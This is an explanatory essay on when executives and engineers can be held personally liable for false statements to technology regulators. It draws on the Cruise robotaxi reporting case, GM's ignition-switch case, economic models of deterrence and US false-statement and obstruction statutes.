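# Personal Liability of Executives and Engineers for False Statements to Technology Regulators

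## Who answers when a company misleads its regulator

Safety regulators depend on companies for much of what they know about the reactors, aircraft and driverless cars those companies build or run. When a company gives a regulator false information, the law can often hold the people who wrote, approved or signed the statement personally liable along with the company, but usually only the company is penalized.

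Several kinds of law try to hold individuals liable when a company misleads its regulator, on the theory that people who face punishment themselves will tell the regulator more. Critics reply that these people will also be more careful about what they put in writing, which can leave everyone worse informed. Legislators who regulate AI developers now face the same choice about individual liability, but so far their laws and bills mostly penalize the company.

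### The Cruise case

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes within one day and to update the report on the tenth day. Each report must include a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its one-day report on the afternoon of October 3. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, which settled the matter with the company,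 the report left out everything the car did after it first stopped. The ten-day report left out the same events. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

On the morning of October 3, Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call. They did not mention the dragging, and the video they tried to play broke up before it reached that part. They uploaded the full video at 1:40 p.m., so NHTSA already had footage of the dragging when it received the one-day report, which did not mention it, at 2:37 p.m.

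GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing with California's utilities commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator. An engineer, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out from the car's data that it had moved again with the woman beneath it. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. to a chat channel with 77 colleagues in it. Managers discussed it in two meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., which at least 109 people attended in total. At a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA call, a deputy general counsel considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes.

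NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million on Cruise. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. They settled the charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises, in this case for three years. The Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility and would pay a $500,000 fine. California's utilities commission separately fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million. GM's settlement with the injured woman was worth at least $8 million, a source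 told Reuters in a story that Claims Journal carried.

Prosecutors charged only Cruise LLC. Official announcements and press coverage show no criminal charges against any Cruise executive, lawyer or engineer over the reports, though a sealed case would not appear there. NHTSA agreed that once Cruise had paid and the order had expired, the company's current and former directors, officers and employees would be free of civil penalties over crash reports Cruise had filed by the time the order took effect in September 2024. The order's basic term ran for two years, to September 2026, and could be extended by one year. The order does not rule out criminal charges.

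Many of those involved lost their jobs. The chief executive and a co-founder resigned, and Cruise fired nine executives, including its chief operating officer and its chief legal and policy officer. Prosecutors then gave the company credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. GM announced in December 2024 that it would close the robotaxi business, citing its cost, and NHTSA ended its separate safety investigation the next month, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

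GM had faced a similar case on a far larger scale. In 2015 it admitted that it had failed to disclose an ignition-switch defect to NHTSA. By then it had acknowledged 15 deaths from the defect, according to the Department of Justice. GM agreed to pay $900 million under another deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged no employees. Preet Bharara, the US attorney who announced the deal, said he understood the calls to hold individuals accountable but suggested that his office was unable to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Why No GM Employees Have Been Prosecuted for Faulty Ignitions* (2015). The Department of Justice's principles for prosecuting businesses state that investigations should hold culpable individuals accountable "and not just the corporation". Investigations often fail to do this, partly because of how companies produce statements to regulators.

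### From data to signature

A statement to a regulator usually passes through several people. An engineer produces the data, a manager selects what seems relevant, a lawyer edits the wording, and an executive approves or signs the result. The statement loses detail at each step, and each person can believe, often reasonably, that someone else has checked the point that later matters.

Cruise's chain was looser than most. A paralegal drafted the one-day report, and company policy required a deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve it. The draft described the other car as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise vehicle. The final version changed this to "deflecting" and dropped a line saying that the Cruise car was undamaged. Nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. The paralegal told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about it, but the deputy general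 counsel whose approval he needed had regarded the movement as the biggest issue that morning.

Even fewer people handled the ten-day report. The paralegal had authority to decide alone whether anything needed updating, and needed a supervisor's approval only if he decided that something did. He asked colleagues in a chat message whether there were any updates to the incident, and in particular any news of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database, and filed a report stating that there were no updates, without anyone else reviewing it.

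More than 100 people at the company knew more than the man who filed both reports, and the engineer who had discovered the dragging does not appear among those who drafted or edited them. Even the chief legal officer said he attended a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles on October 3 without knowing that the car had dragged anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship" and that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

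That second finding deserves some caution, because the firm was investigating its own clients and did not interview the regulators. Its evidence was also mixed. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which suggests it was not trying to hide the contents. But some employees recalled a colleague saying they were lucky the California regulators had not noticed the dragging.

Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for an offense that includes intent to influence an investigation. The two positions can be reconciled, though not easily. Prosecutors may have seen more than Quinn Emanuel had reported, and a company may accept a charge to end a case with a modest fine. A company can also admit intent without anyone identifying who had it. NHTSA likewise said that "Cruise was aware" of the dragging when it filed. That was true of the company as a whole, but the man who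 filed the report said he did not know about the dragging at the time. To convict an individual, a prosecutor has to prove that the same person had the knowledge and the intent and took some part in the false report.

### What the terms mean

Here, a *false statement* means an untrue or misleading assertion made to a public authority. Some laws also count concealment. Cruise's one-day report omitted facts that the form required. Its ten-day report then asserted that there was nothing to update.

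A statement is *material* if it is capable of influencing a decision of the authority that receives it. It does not have to actually influence one, so the fact that NHTSA already had the video does not by itself make a statement immaterial. The dragging was clearly relevant to NHTSA's work. An agency official raised it with Cruise on October 13, and three days later NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

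*Mental state* means what the law requires a person to have known or intended, ranging from carelessness through recklessness to knowledge. People who work on the same document can have different mental states. The paralegal was at worst careless. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they read the form as asking only about the collision itself. The firm thought this reading was hard to reconcile with the form's plain words, but a person who sincerely held it was mistaken rather than lying. Someone who knew about the dragging, knew that the form required it and let the report go anyway would have acted knowingly. Quinn Emanuel did not identify such a person.

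*Candor* means giving a regulator accurate information that is complete enough not to mislead, including the unfavorable facts. Cruise's staff planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. During the NHTSA call, the engineer said, or agreed with a regulator who said, that the last thing anyone would want is to move a car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, and the remark was true in general. Weeks later, his colleagues worried that it had left NHTSA believing the car had never moved.

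*Defensive documentation* is the practice of writing, hedging, multiplying or omitting records mainly to protect oneself from later blame. There is little sign of it in the Cruise case. Employees freely shared their discoveries, doubts and tactics in chat messages, so investigators could often reconstruct who knew what to the minute. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks Cruise's conduct was probably more transparent than what an outsider would find at most major technology companies. This is one commentator's impression, but it raises the awkward possibility that a company whose staff write less down may look better after an accident.

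### Four routes to the individual

Criminal false-statement statutes punish anyone who knowingly gives the government materially false information. Prosecutors have to prove what one particular person knew, and in a chain like Cruise's, that evidence is spread across many people.

Under its deliberate misconduct rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can sanction individuals, licensed or not, for deliberate violations and knowingly false submissions. The commission can do so without a criminal trial, but it must show that the person acted deliberately.

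Under a senior-manager regime, a firm assigns each major responsibility to a named person before anything goes wrong, and the regulator can sanction that person for failures in it. Such a regime would have required Cruise to name in advance the person responsible for its dealings with regulators.

An executive certification is a signed statement by a senior officer that a report is accurate or that the company complies with a rule. The best-known example is the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires for the financial reports of US public companies. If NHTSA had required a certification for the ten-day report, the paralegal could not have filed it alone, though the executive who signed might still have relied on the paralegal's word.

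### Two outcomes to measure

Whether any of these instruments works depends on whether regulators receive truer and fuller information and whether record-keeping inside the company becomes more defensive. These are separate questions, because a company can become more candid with regulators while its employees become more defensive in what they write internally.

If everyone in Cruise's chain had faced personal sanctions in October 2023, the lawyers reviewing the one-day report would have had a strong reason to add a sentence about the dragging, and NHTSA would have received a better report. But the engineer, also fearing sanctions, might have phoned one superior about his discovery instead of posting it to 77 colleagues at 3:45 in the morning. The colleague taking notes might have left out the "biggest issue". If the report had still gone out incomplete, investigators would have had much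 less evidence. Cruise's own safety staff might also have learned of the dragging later, which would have been harmful even if nobody was trying to assign blame.

Personal liability could also fail to make reports more informative. Executives and engineers who fear liability can send a regulator longer reports that include every qualification but put the one important fact deep in an appendix. This would look like an improvement if measured by the number of pages or filings. The number of detected false statements is also a flawed measure, because it rises when enforcement improves as well as when honesty declines, and it leaves out those that go undetected.

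Personal liability should be compared with penalizing the company alone. While settling with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about what its automated driving system had done. The gain was small, because those were low-speed crashes without severe injuries, but regulators did get fuller information by penalizing only the company. The case for personal liability therefore depends on how much candor it adds beyond what a company penalty would produce, and on how much defensive record-keeping comes with it.

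## What incentive theory predicts about personal penalties

When a regulator fines a company, the employee who wrote the false statement loses nothing unless the company penalizes her. It can withhold her bonus, dismiss her or sue her. If she would lose less from all of these penalties than she stands to gain by lying, a bigger company fine may not deter her.

Suppose an engineer can gain $50,000 in pay and promotion by hiding a failed safety test. There is a 10% chance that she will be caught and dismissed, which would cost her $200,000 in lost earnings. Her expected loss is 10% of $200,000, or $20,000, so hiding the test leaves her $30,000 better off on average. If she would also face a personal penalty costing her $500,000, such as a heavy fine or a ban from her profession, her expected loss rises to 10% of $700,000, or $70,000, and hiding the test leaves her $20,000 worse off on average.

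These figures are invented, and many engineers would report the test regardless of the payoff. A personal sanction deters those who would be tempted only if they expect it to follow discovery. If regulators sanction the engineer in only half the cases where they discover the lie, her expected loss is $45,000 and she again gains by hiding the test. She breaks even when the chance of a sanction after discovery is 60%. NHTSA had the full video of the Cruise crash within a day, but the public record shows no charges against any individual.

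### Why company discipline falls short

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, set out the basic economic case for punishing employees even when their company is already liable. A company can dismiss an employee, but he may find another job. It can sue him, but it can recover only the assets he owns and it can find. The state can usually collect more, because the threat of jail for not paying a criminal fine gives him a strong reason to borrow from friends and relatives.

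In the paper's worked example, an accident that does $500,000 of harm has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if he is careful. Taking care costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so society benefits if he is careful. The company's harshest penalty after an accident is withholding his pay of about $32,000, which still leaves him about $1,000 better off being careless. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, he is about $2,000 better off being careful.

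The company gains as well, even though its wages must now include $1,000 to compensate him for the risk of the fine. Its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents. By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell see little benefit in raising the company's own penalty above the harm done. A company that already pays for the full harm has every reason to make its employees careful, and a heavier penalty gives it no more power over them. They do allow that a heavier penalty might lead the company to monitor its employees more closely, or to raise their pay so that they have more to lose if dismissed.

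In their model of accidents, the company pays for every accident, so it wants careful employees. False statements differ because a company whose engineer hides a failed test may win approval for its product and never get caught. It then has less reason to discipline her and might even promote her. When a company sometimes escapes liability, Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance that the company is caught. If the harm is $10 million and the chance is 10%, the penalty should be $100 million.

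However, very large company penalties can discourage companies from monitoring their employees. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which five employees break the law if their company does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offense. The company expects to pay one penalty. If it monitors its employees, only three of them offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, partly because the company's own records can be used against it. It then expects to pay one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, and a larger penalty increases that advantage.

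Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend high penalties that fall substantially, though not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. This also makes internal discipline more believable to employees, who often cannot tell whether anyone reviews their work and may reasonably doubt that a company would report a false statement if doing so would only bring a penalty on itself. Hamdani and Klement, two legal scholars, make the related argument that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring.

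The design of the company's penalty therefore affects how well a personal one works. If a harsh company fine leads the engineer's employer to stop auditing test records, and her chance of discovery falls from 10% to 5%, her expected loss is only $35,000 even with the personal penalty, so she hides the test. The chance of discovery may matter even more than it does in this calculation. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a high chance of a modest penalty deters people more than a low chance of a severe one, even when the expected penalty is the same.

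### Who should bear the penalty

A false statement often depends on decisions at more than one level of a company. At Cruise, a paralegal wrote that there were no updates to report, and the company's procedures let him file the report without review. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) models a similar situation, in which an employee decides how carefully to handle a hazard and managers decide how much to produce or to spend on safety.

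In incentive theory, it makes no difference under ideal conditions whether the state fines the company or the employee. If it fines the company, the company cuts the pay of careless employees. If it fines employees, they demand higher pay from companies that expose them to more risk. Either way, both the company and the employee take the harm into account. Fining each for the full harm would count it twice and lead to too much precaution.

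This result requires pay to respond to both the employee's conduct and the company's, and often it cannot. Managers may be unable to watch daily work or trace a failure to one person. The harm may appear only after the employee has left, and a union contract may fix wages. If pay responds to the company's conduct but not the employee's, Segerson and Tietenberg find that the state should fine the employee. If pay responds only to the employee's conduct, the state should fine the company. If pay responds to neither, the state should penalize both.

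Statements to safety regulators probably come closest to the last case. A false test report may go undiscovered for years, many people may have edited it, and few engineers negotiate their salaries based on how well their employer checks its filings. The model therefore supports personal penalties in addition to company ones, at least where discovery is slow and responsibility is hard to trace. But under those conditions, a regulator will also struggle to identify the right person to punish.

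### How the cost returns to the company

Someone who receives a personal fine, even a large one, may not end up paying it. Under *indemnification*, the company pays an employee's legal costs, settlements or fines. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers many of the same costs, and they can raise salaries in advance to compensate for the risk.

If the engineer expects her company to reimburse half of her $500,000 sanction, her expected loss falls from $70,000 to $45,000, and hiding the test becomes profitable again. The same is true of any reimbursement above 40%.

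Polinsky and Shavell would allow indemnification and insurance, provided that the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. The company then pays for any carelessness that its promise to cover employees encourages, so it will make that promise only if protecting them from risk is worth more than the carelessness costs. This reasoning is weaker for false statements, because a company that expects to profit from a lie and avoid detection will readily cover the employee who tells it.

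Law and insurance policies put some limits on shifting personal penalties to a company or insurer. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets a company cover fines, settlements and legal costs for someone who acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, so a person who settles without admitting anything may still be covered. Segerson and Tietenberg note that insurance typically does not cover fines, particularly criminal fines that require proof of a guilty mind.

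A company cannot serve an employee's prison sentence or lift her industry ban, although it could secretly compensate her for some of the income she loses to a ban. These sanctions should therefore deter more reliably than a fine of similar severity. Prison also deters people who have too little money to pay a large fine, but it is expensive for the state, so both pairs of economists prefer to imprison employees only when their conduct falls below a set standard. If courts never made mistakes, everyone would meet the standard under that rule and the state would not have to imprison anyone.

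### When an honest manager writes less

Courts and regulators make mistakes, and knowing this can give honest people a reason to be vague. Suppose an honest manager has to describe a safety problem to a regulator. If he gives specifics, such as a failure rate and its likely cause, there is a 1% chance that his statement will later look false and lead to a mistaken accusation that costs him $2 million. If he writes something vague, such as "some anomalies were observed during testing", the chance is 0.1%. His expected cost is $20,000 for the specific statement and $2,000 for the vague one, so vagueness saves him $18,000 on average.

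Polinsky and Shavell recognize that an employee who fears a court will wrongly find him careless may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile activities altogether, especially if he is risk-averse. Excessive precaution in building a product at least tends to make it safer, but an employee writing to a regulator can often protect himself most easily by saying less.

The manager's calculation depends heavily on the rules. Each variation below changes one thing in the original example, and the numbers are again illustrative.

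| Change to the example | Expected cost of a specific statement | Expected cost of a vague statement | Saving from vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| The law requires knowledge, which cuts both risks to a tenth | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| Better fact-finding halves both risks | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| The company covers $1.5 million of the manager's loss | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
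| A vague statement also carries a 2% risk of a $1 million penalty for omission | $20,000 | $22,000 | −$2,000 |

Requiring proof of knowledge protects the honest manager, who did not know that anything he wrote was false, but it also protects the engineer. If knowledge is so hard to prove that regulators can sanction her only half the time when they discover her lie, she again gains by hiding the test. The same rule can therefore make the manager more candid and the engineer less so. Legislators have to guess which kind of person is more common, and how much worse a deliberate lie is than a large number of vague reports.

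A knowledge standard also rewards people who avoid learning bad news. The manager can ask his staff not to send him the details, and then truthfully say that he did not know them. If he deliberately avoided confirming a fact he believed was probably true, courts often treat this *willful blindness* as knowledge, but a prosecutor still has to show that he suspected the truth.

Better fact-finding is less of a compromise because it can protect honest people and make dishonest ones easier to punish. But it depends on good evidence, and managers who fear liability may keep fewer records. Indemnification also looks better from the honest manager's position than it did from the engineer's. Ideally it would cover people who made honest mistakes and not people who lied. This is roughly the aim of the Delaware rule, but after a settlement it is often unclear whether someone lied or made an honest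 mistake.

A penalty for omission can remove the advantage of vagueness, and in the example it does so once its expected cost exceeds $18,000. But if the law does not say clearly which facts a report must contain, the manager's safest response is to include everything, which makes the failure rate hard to find in a very long report. A duty to report particular facts, such as any movement of a vehicle after a collision, should lead to less over-reporting than a general duty to be complete.

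### Blame avoidance and defensive risk management

The economic models treat the manager as an individual calculating alone, while scholars of organizations have described how whole institutions adapt when their members fear blame. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to British accountants, the accounting professor Power (2004) distinguishes *primary risk* from *secondary risk*. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments have increasingly turned from managing primary risks to managing secondary ones.

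Power considers this rational for each auditor but dangerous for society, which relies on auditors to find errors in accounts. Similarly, a safety manager can spend his time making a hazard less likely or making sure nobody can blame him for it. Power's evidence is thin. He describes his review of some 20 years of accounting magazines as impressionistic, and he was writing about a broad trend rather than the effect of any particular penalty. But his distinction fits the honest manager who replaces a failure rate with a reference to anomalies well.

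*Risk Regulation Under Pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) studied six areas of British risk regulation, found substantial pressure for more openness in only three, and examined how the organizations in those three responded. One was the management of child sex offenders after their release from prison. A 1997 law required the police to keep a register of these offenders' names and addresses, which made it easier to blame officials if a registered offender committed another crime.

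The officials responded by sharing decisions among several agencies and adopting written checklists for assessing risk. Sharing decisions led the agencies to exchange more information, and the checklists were supposed to help them direct scarce resources to the most dangerous cases. But shared decisions also meant that no single agency would bear all the blame, and many of the officials told Hood and Rothstein that the checklists would give them a defense if something went wrong. These officials faced public exposure but no new personal penalties, so the case is only an analogy for false-statement laws. Still, it suggests that the same practice can serve both safety and self-protection, which makes defensive behavior hard to identify from the outside.

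Hood later described how officials avoid blame by managing how events appear, giving someone else formal responsibility, or adopting procedures that are easy to defend. In a company whose employees face personal liability, these might mean using vaguer wording, having a more junior employee sign, and adding checklists and approvals. Massey, a political scientist who reviewed Hood's book on the subject, highlights Hood's point that people commonly give potential losses more weight than equal gains. If so, the manager in the example may choose vague wording even when a specific statement would bring him $18,000 or more in faster approvals and goodwill.

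Fear of blame has benefits too. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2010) that blame can help establish who is responsible for what, and Massey notes that it discourages people from bending safety and anti-corruption rules. Whether fear makes people check the facts or merely protect themselves probably depends on which is easier, as in the manager's example.

### Predictions to test

If these arguments are right, personal sanctions should reduce lying most where company discipline is weakest, such as among employees about to retire, those who would lose their jobs anyway if the truth came out, and those whose companies profit from the lie. If false statements decline no more in these groups than in others, the economic case for adding personal sanctions to company ones is weaker than these arguments suggest.

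Sanctions that regulators rarely impose should have little effect, however severe they are. Prison and industry bans should deter more than fines that companies or insurers can reimburse. If a law that threatens large personal fines made people noticeably more honest, even though cases were rare and indemnification was generous, that would be evidence against the models. It would suggest that people respond more to the shame of an accusation, or to having signed their names, than to the expected penalty.

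Defensive documentation should increase most where the law punishes carelessness and where honest people think mistaken accusations are likely. It should increase less where the law requires proof that a person knew a statement was false, or where it clearly protects honest mistakes. Researchers can survey people about whether they write more cautiously under such rules, but comparing actual documents would be better evidence.

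Penalties for omission should make reports longer as well as more complete, unless the law specifies which facts to include. Making signers liable should lead companies to add reviewers and collect signed assurances from subordinates. If the added reviewers catch more errors, accountability experiments should find that people who must answer for a statement get more facts right. If they mainly spread the blame, reports should carry more signatures but contain about as many errors as before.

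## How the US false-statements statute reaches individuals

The main US law against lying to federal regulators is section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, which grew out of an 1863 statute. It applies to "whoever" knowingly makes a materially false statement in a federal matter, so engineers and executives can break it as well as companies. In 2015 prosecutors used it to charge GM with a scheme to conceal its ignition-switch defect. The settlement attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015) gave individuals no protection, yet prosecutors charged none. The statute is broad, but its mental-state requirement makes it hard to use against people who each handled only part of a report.

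### The elements of the offense

The U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* (section 1001) makes it an offense to conceal a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", to make a materially false statement, or to make or use a document that one knows contains such a statement. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a guide for tax prosecutors, the prosecution in a case about a false statement or document must prove that the defendant made the statement or used the document, that it was false and material, that it concerned a matter within federal jurisdiction, and that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully.

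Courts read the word "statement" broadly enough to cover a remark on a video call as well as a signed report. The statute applies even if the speaker was not under oath, and even if no law required her to provide the information. Prosecutors can prove that the statement was false with the testimony of a single witness, which is traditionally not enough for perjury.

Even a simple false denial can be a crime. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents had asked a union officer whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented, and he had falsely answered "no". Some appeals courts had made an exception for people who simply denied their guilt, but the Supreme Court found no such exception in the statute. A person may refuse to answer a question but may not knowingly give a false answer.

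Federal jurisdiction includes anything an agency has authority to investigate, even if the agency cannot make a binding decision. The statement does not have to reach the agency. According to the manual, one appeals court applied the section to falsified test reports that went to a private firm building a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the plant. Modern Federal Jury Instructions' *False Statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001)* describes a similar case involving a false statement to a state agency that regulated water quality under federal rules. A filing made to a state agency purely under state law would normally fall outside the section. The defendant does not have to know that the matter is federal.

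In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement was material. Jurors must consider what the person said, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement could have influenced that decision. A statement can be material even if the agency disbelieved it or never read it. When one defendant argued that the amounts on his false tax forms were too ludicrous for any official to believe, the appeals court replied that such large amounts "cry out for attention".

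An individual faces up to five years in prison, or eight if the offense involves terrorism or certain other crimes. The maximum fine is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is greater. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, starting when the person makes the statement or submits the document. If an engineer submits a false test result and the defect first causes an accident six years later, prosecutors can no longer charge her under section 1001 for that submission.

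### Knowledge, willfulness and willful blindness

A person acts knowingly if she knows her statement is false. Courts disagree about what "willfully" adds. Some appeals courts require only that she made the statement deliberately and knew it was false, while others also require that she knew in a general sense that her conduct was unlawful. The Justice Department has taken the second, stricter view since 2014, and it tells prosecutors to request a matching jury instruction even where the local courts would let them prove less. Under either view, prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant had heard of section 1001.

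The courts also disagree about whether the defendant must have intended to deceive anyone. Three federal appeals courts have held that this intent is required, but most have held that it is not, and the department agrees with the majority.

These rules protect an engineer who misreads a form or honestly believes she is allowed to leave out an aborted test. A dishonest engineer can claim to have made the same mistakes, and prosecutors must then disprove that claim beyond a reasonable doubt, usually with messages, drafts and colleagues' testimony.

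Several courts have accepted willful blindness as proof of knowledge under section 1001. The Supreme Court gave the usual test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that criminal courts have since followed. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial risk, does not meet this test, nor does negligence, which is failing to know of a risk one should have known about. A busy executive who never asks about test failures is therefore in a different position from one who suspects them and cancels the meeting where she would have heard the details.

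The GM case shows how hard the test is to meet. GM appointed three senior managers in turn as "champions" to push the switch problem through its committees. Steinzor (2015), a law professor who favors more prosecutions of executives, argued that investigators should treat the champions as key targets because their failure to act might show willful blindness. But a prosecutor would have to show that a particular champion believed the switch was probably a safety defect and avoided finding out. One champion told GM's investigators he did not remember anyone calling him that. Steinzor also wrote that criminal law typically judges intent by what a "reasonable person" would do. That standard fits carelessness better than it fits section 1001. Under section 1001, a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances but must find that the defendant actually had it.

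### Misleading, ambiguous and mistaken statements

A statement can mislead a regulator without being false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because the questioner was responsible for following up on an unresponsive answer.

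Appeals courts apply the same defense to section 1001, though they interpret it narrowly. One court reversed the conviction of a woman who had truthfully denied being convicted of any offense listed in a question, although she had been convicted of a similar one. However, the Supreme Court noted in *Bronston* that fraud law goes further in punishing people who create false impressions with true statements, since they usually select and arrange the facts. A company's written report to a regulator is closer to that situation than to a courtroom exchange.

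The Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. United States* (2025) that a related law on false statements to banks and bank regulators does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The ruling helps defendants who argue that their statements were literally true, but it may not fully apply to section 1001, which also covers fraudulent statements and concealment.

Prosecutors can use the concealment clause against a misleading omission only if the defendant committed an affirmative act that hid the fact, and a statute, regulation or government form required her to disclose it. In *United States v. Harra* (2021), a federal appeals court added that she must have had fair notice of this duty. The wording of the agency's form can therefore determine whether an omission is criminal. Leaving out failed tests may be a crime if the form asks for the results of every test run, but is much harder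 to prosecute if the form asks the company to "describe its testing". Clear questions also help prevent overlong reports, as in the earlier example of the honest manager.

*Harra* also dealt with ambiguous questions. Executives at a Delaware bank left some loans out of the past-due totals the bank reported to regulators, and argued that the reporting rules allowed this. The court held that when a rule is ambiguous, prosecutors must show either that theirs is the only reasonable reading or that the statement was also false under the other reasonable reading. It overturned the executives' false-statement convictions. Other courts have been less protective of defendants. The Justice Department cites rulings that the literal-truth defense does not apply when an answer is true on one reading of an arguably ambiguous question and false on another. In those courts, the jury can decide how the defendant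 understood the question.

Sincere opinions and forecasts are usually safe, even if they prove badly wrong. An engineer who writes "we expect fewer than 1% of units to fail", and believes it, has not knowingly said anything false if 5% later fail. If her own analysis had predicted 5%, she misstated what she believed, and a jury could convict her. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a civil case about statements to investors. It added that an opinion can mislead a reasonable reader if the speaker omits facts about its basis. It is less clear how far this rule about omissions applies to criminal charges under section 1001.

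Vague wording is also hard to prosecute because an indictment should set out the exact words that were false. In one case, a man complained to the FBI that two police officers had "physically mistreated" him, but the indictment accused him of saying that they had "severely beaten" him. An appeals court ruled that the case failed because of the mismatch. A report that refers only to "some anomalies" gives prosecutors little that they can quote and prove false.

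### When knowledge is spread across a company

Preet Bharara, the prosecutor in the GM case, partly attributed the lack of individual charges to how the company divided its work. He said that hiding problems from regulators is illegal, but that responsibility for reporting them is generally spread so widely at carmakers that no single person could be held responsible. He told reporters that an individual employee might have known only some of the facts and taken only one of many steps (Claims Journal, *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees*, 2015).

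Prosecutors cannot combine what different employees knew to convict an individual. If one employee knows that a part failed and another writes that it passed, neither has knowingly lied unless the writer also knew of the failure or the first employee helped bring about the false report. Some courts do allow knowledge to be combined against a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have doubted that approach, especially where a law requires bad intent.

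A person can be guilty without submitting the false report himself. Section 2 of Title 18 applies to anyone who helps another person commit a federal crime or who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it directly. If a manager gives false data to a paralegal who files it in good faith, the law treats the manager as if he had filed it, and the paralegal is innocent. Section 1001's predecessor expressly mentioned people who caused or procured the offense. According to notes in the U.S. Code, revisers dropped those words because section 2 already covered them.

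Prosecutors still have to connect an employee's lie within the company to the company's statement to the regulator. GM's internal investigation found that the engineer responsible for the ignition switch had approved it although it did not meet his own specification. He later had the supplier redesign it without changing the part number. When colleagues asked in 2009 and afterward whether the switch had changed, he said it had not, though he has said he does not remember authorizing the change. Steinzor argued that this conduct should lead to multiple felony counts unless mitigating facts emerged, because it contributed to GM's failure to alert the government. But he made the denials she describes to people within the company, so to convict him under sections 1001 and 2, prosecutors would have had to show that he willfully caused GM to deceive NHTSA, not just that he hid his mistake from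 his employer.

### Obstruction laws and the vehicle-safety provision

Prosecutors can often choose which law to charge under. The wording of the charge against Cruise came from section 1519 of Title 18, which covers false records and carries a much longer maximum sentence than section 1001.

| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum prison term | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | False statements or documents, and concealment | Knowing and willful | 5 years, or 8 in some cases | The falsehood must be material |
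| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Falsifying, altering, hiding or destroying records | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years | Does not cover purely spoken lies |
| 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Obstructing a federal agency's proceeding | Corrupt, meaning with an improper purpose | 5 years, or 8 in terrorism cases | The proceeding must be pending |
| 49 U.S.C. 30170 | Violating section 1001 in required reports to NHTSA | The section 1001 mental state, plus specific intent to mislead about a defect | 15 years | The defect must have caused death or serious injury |

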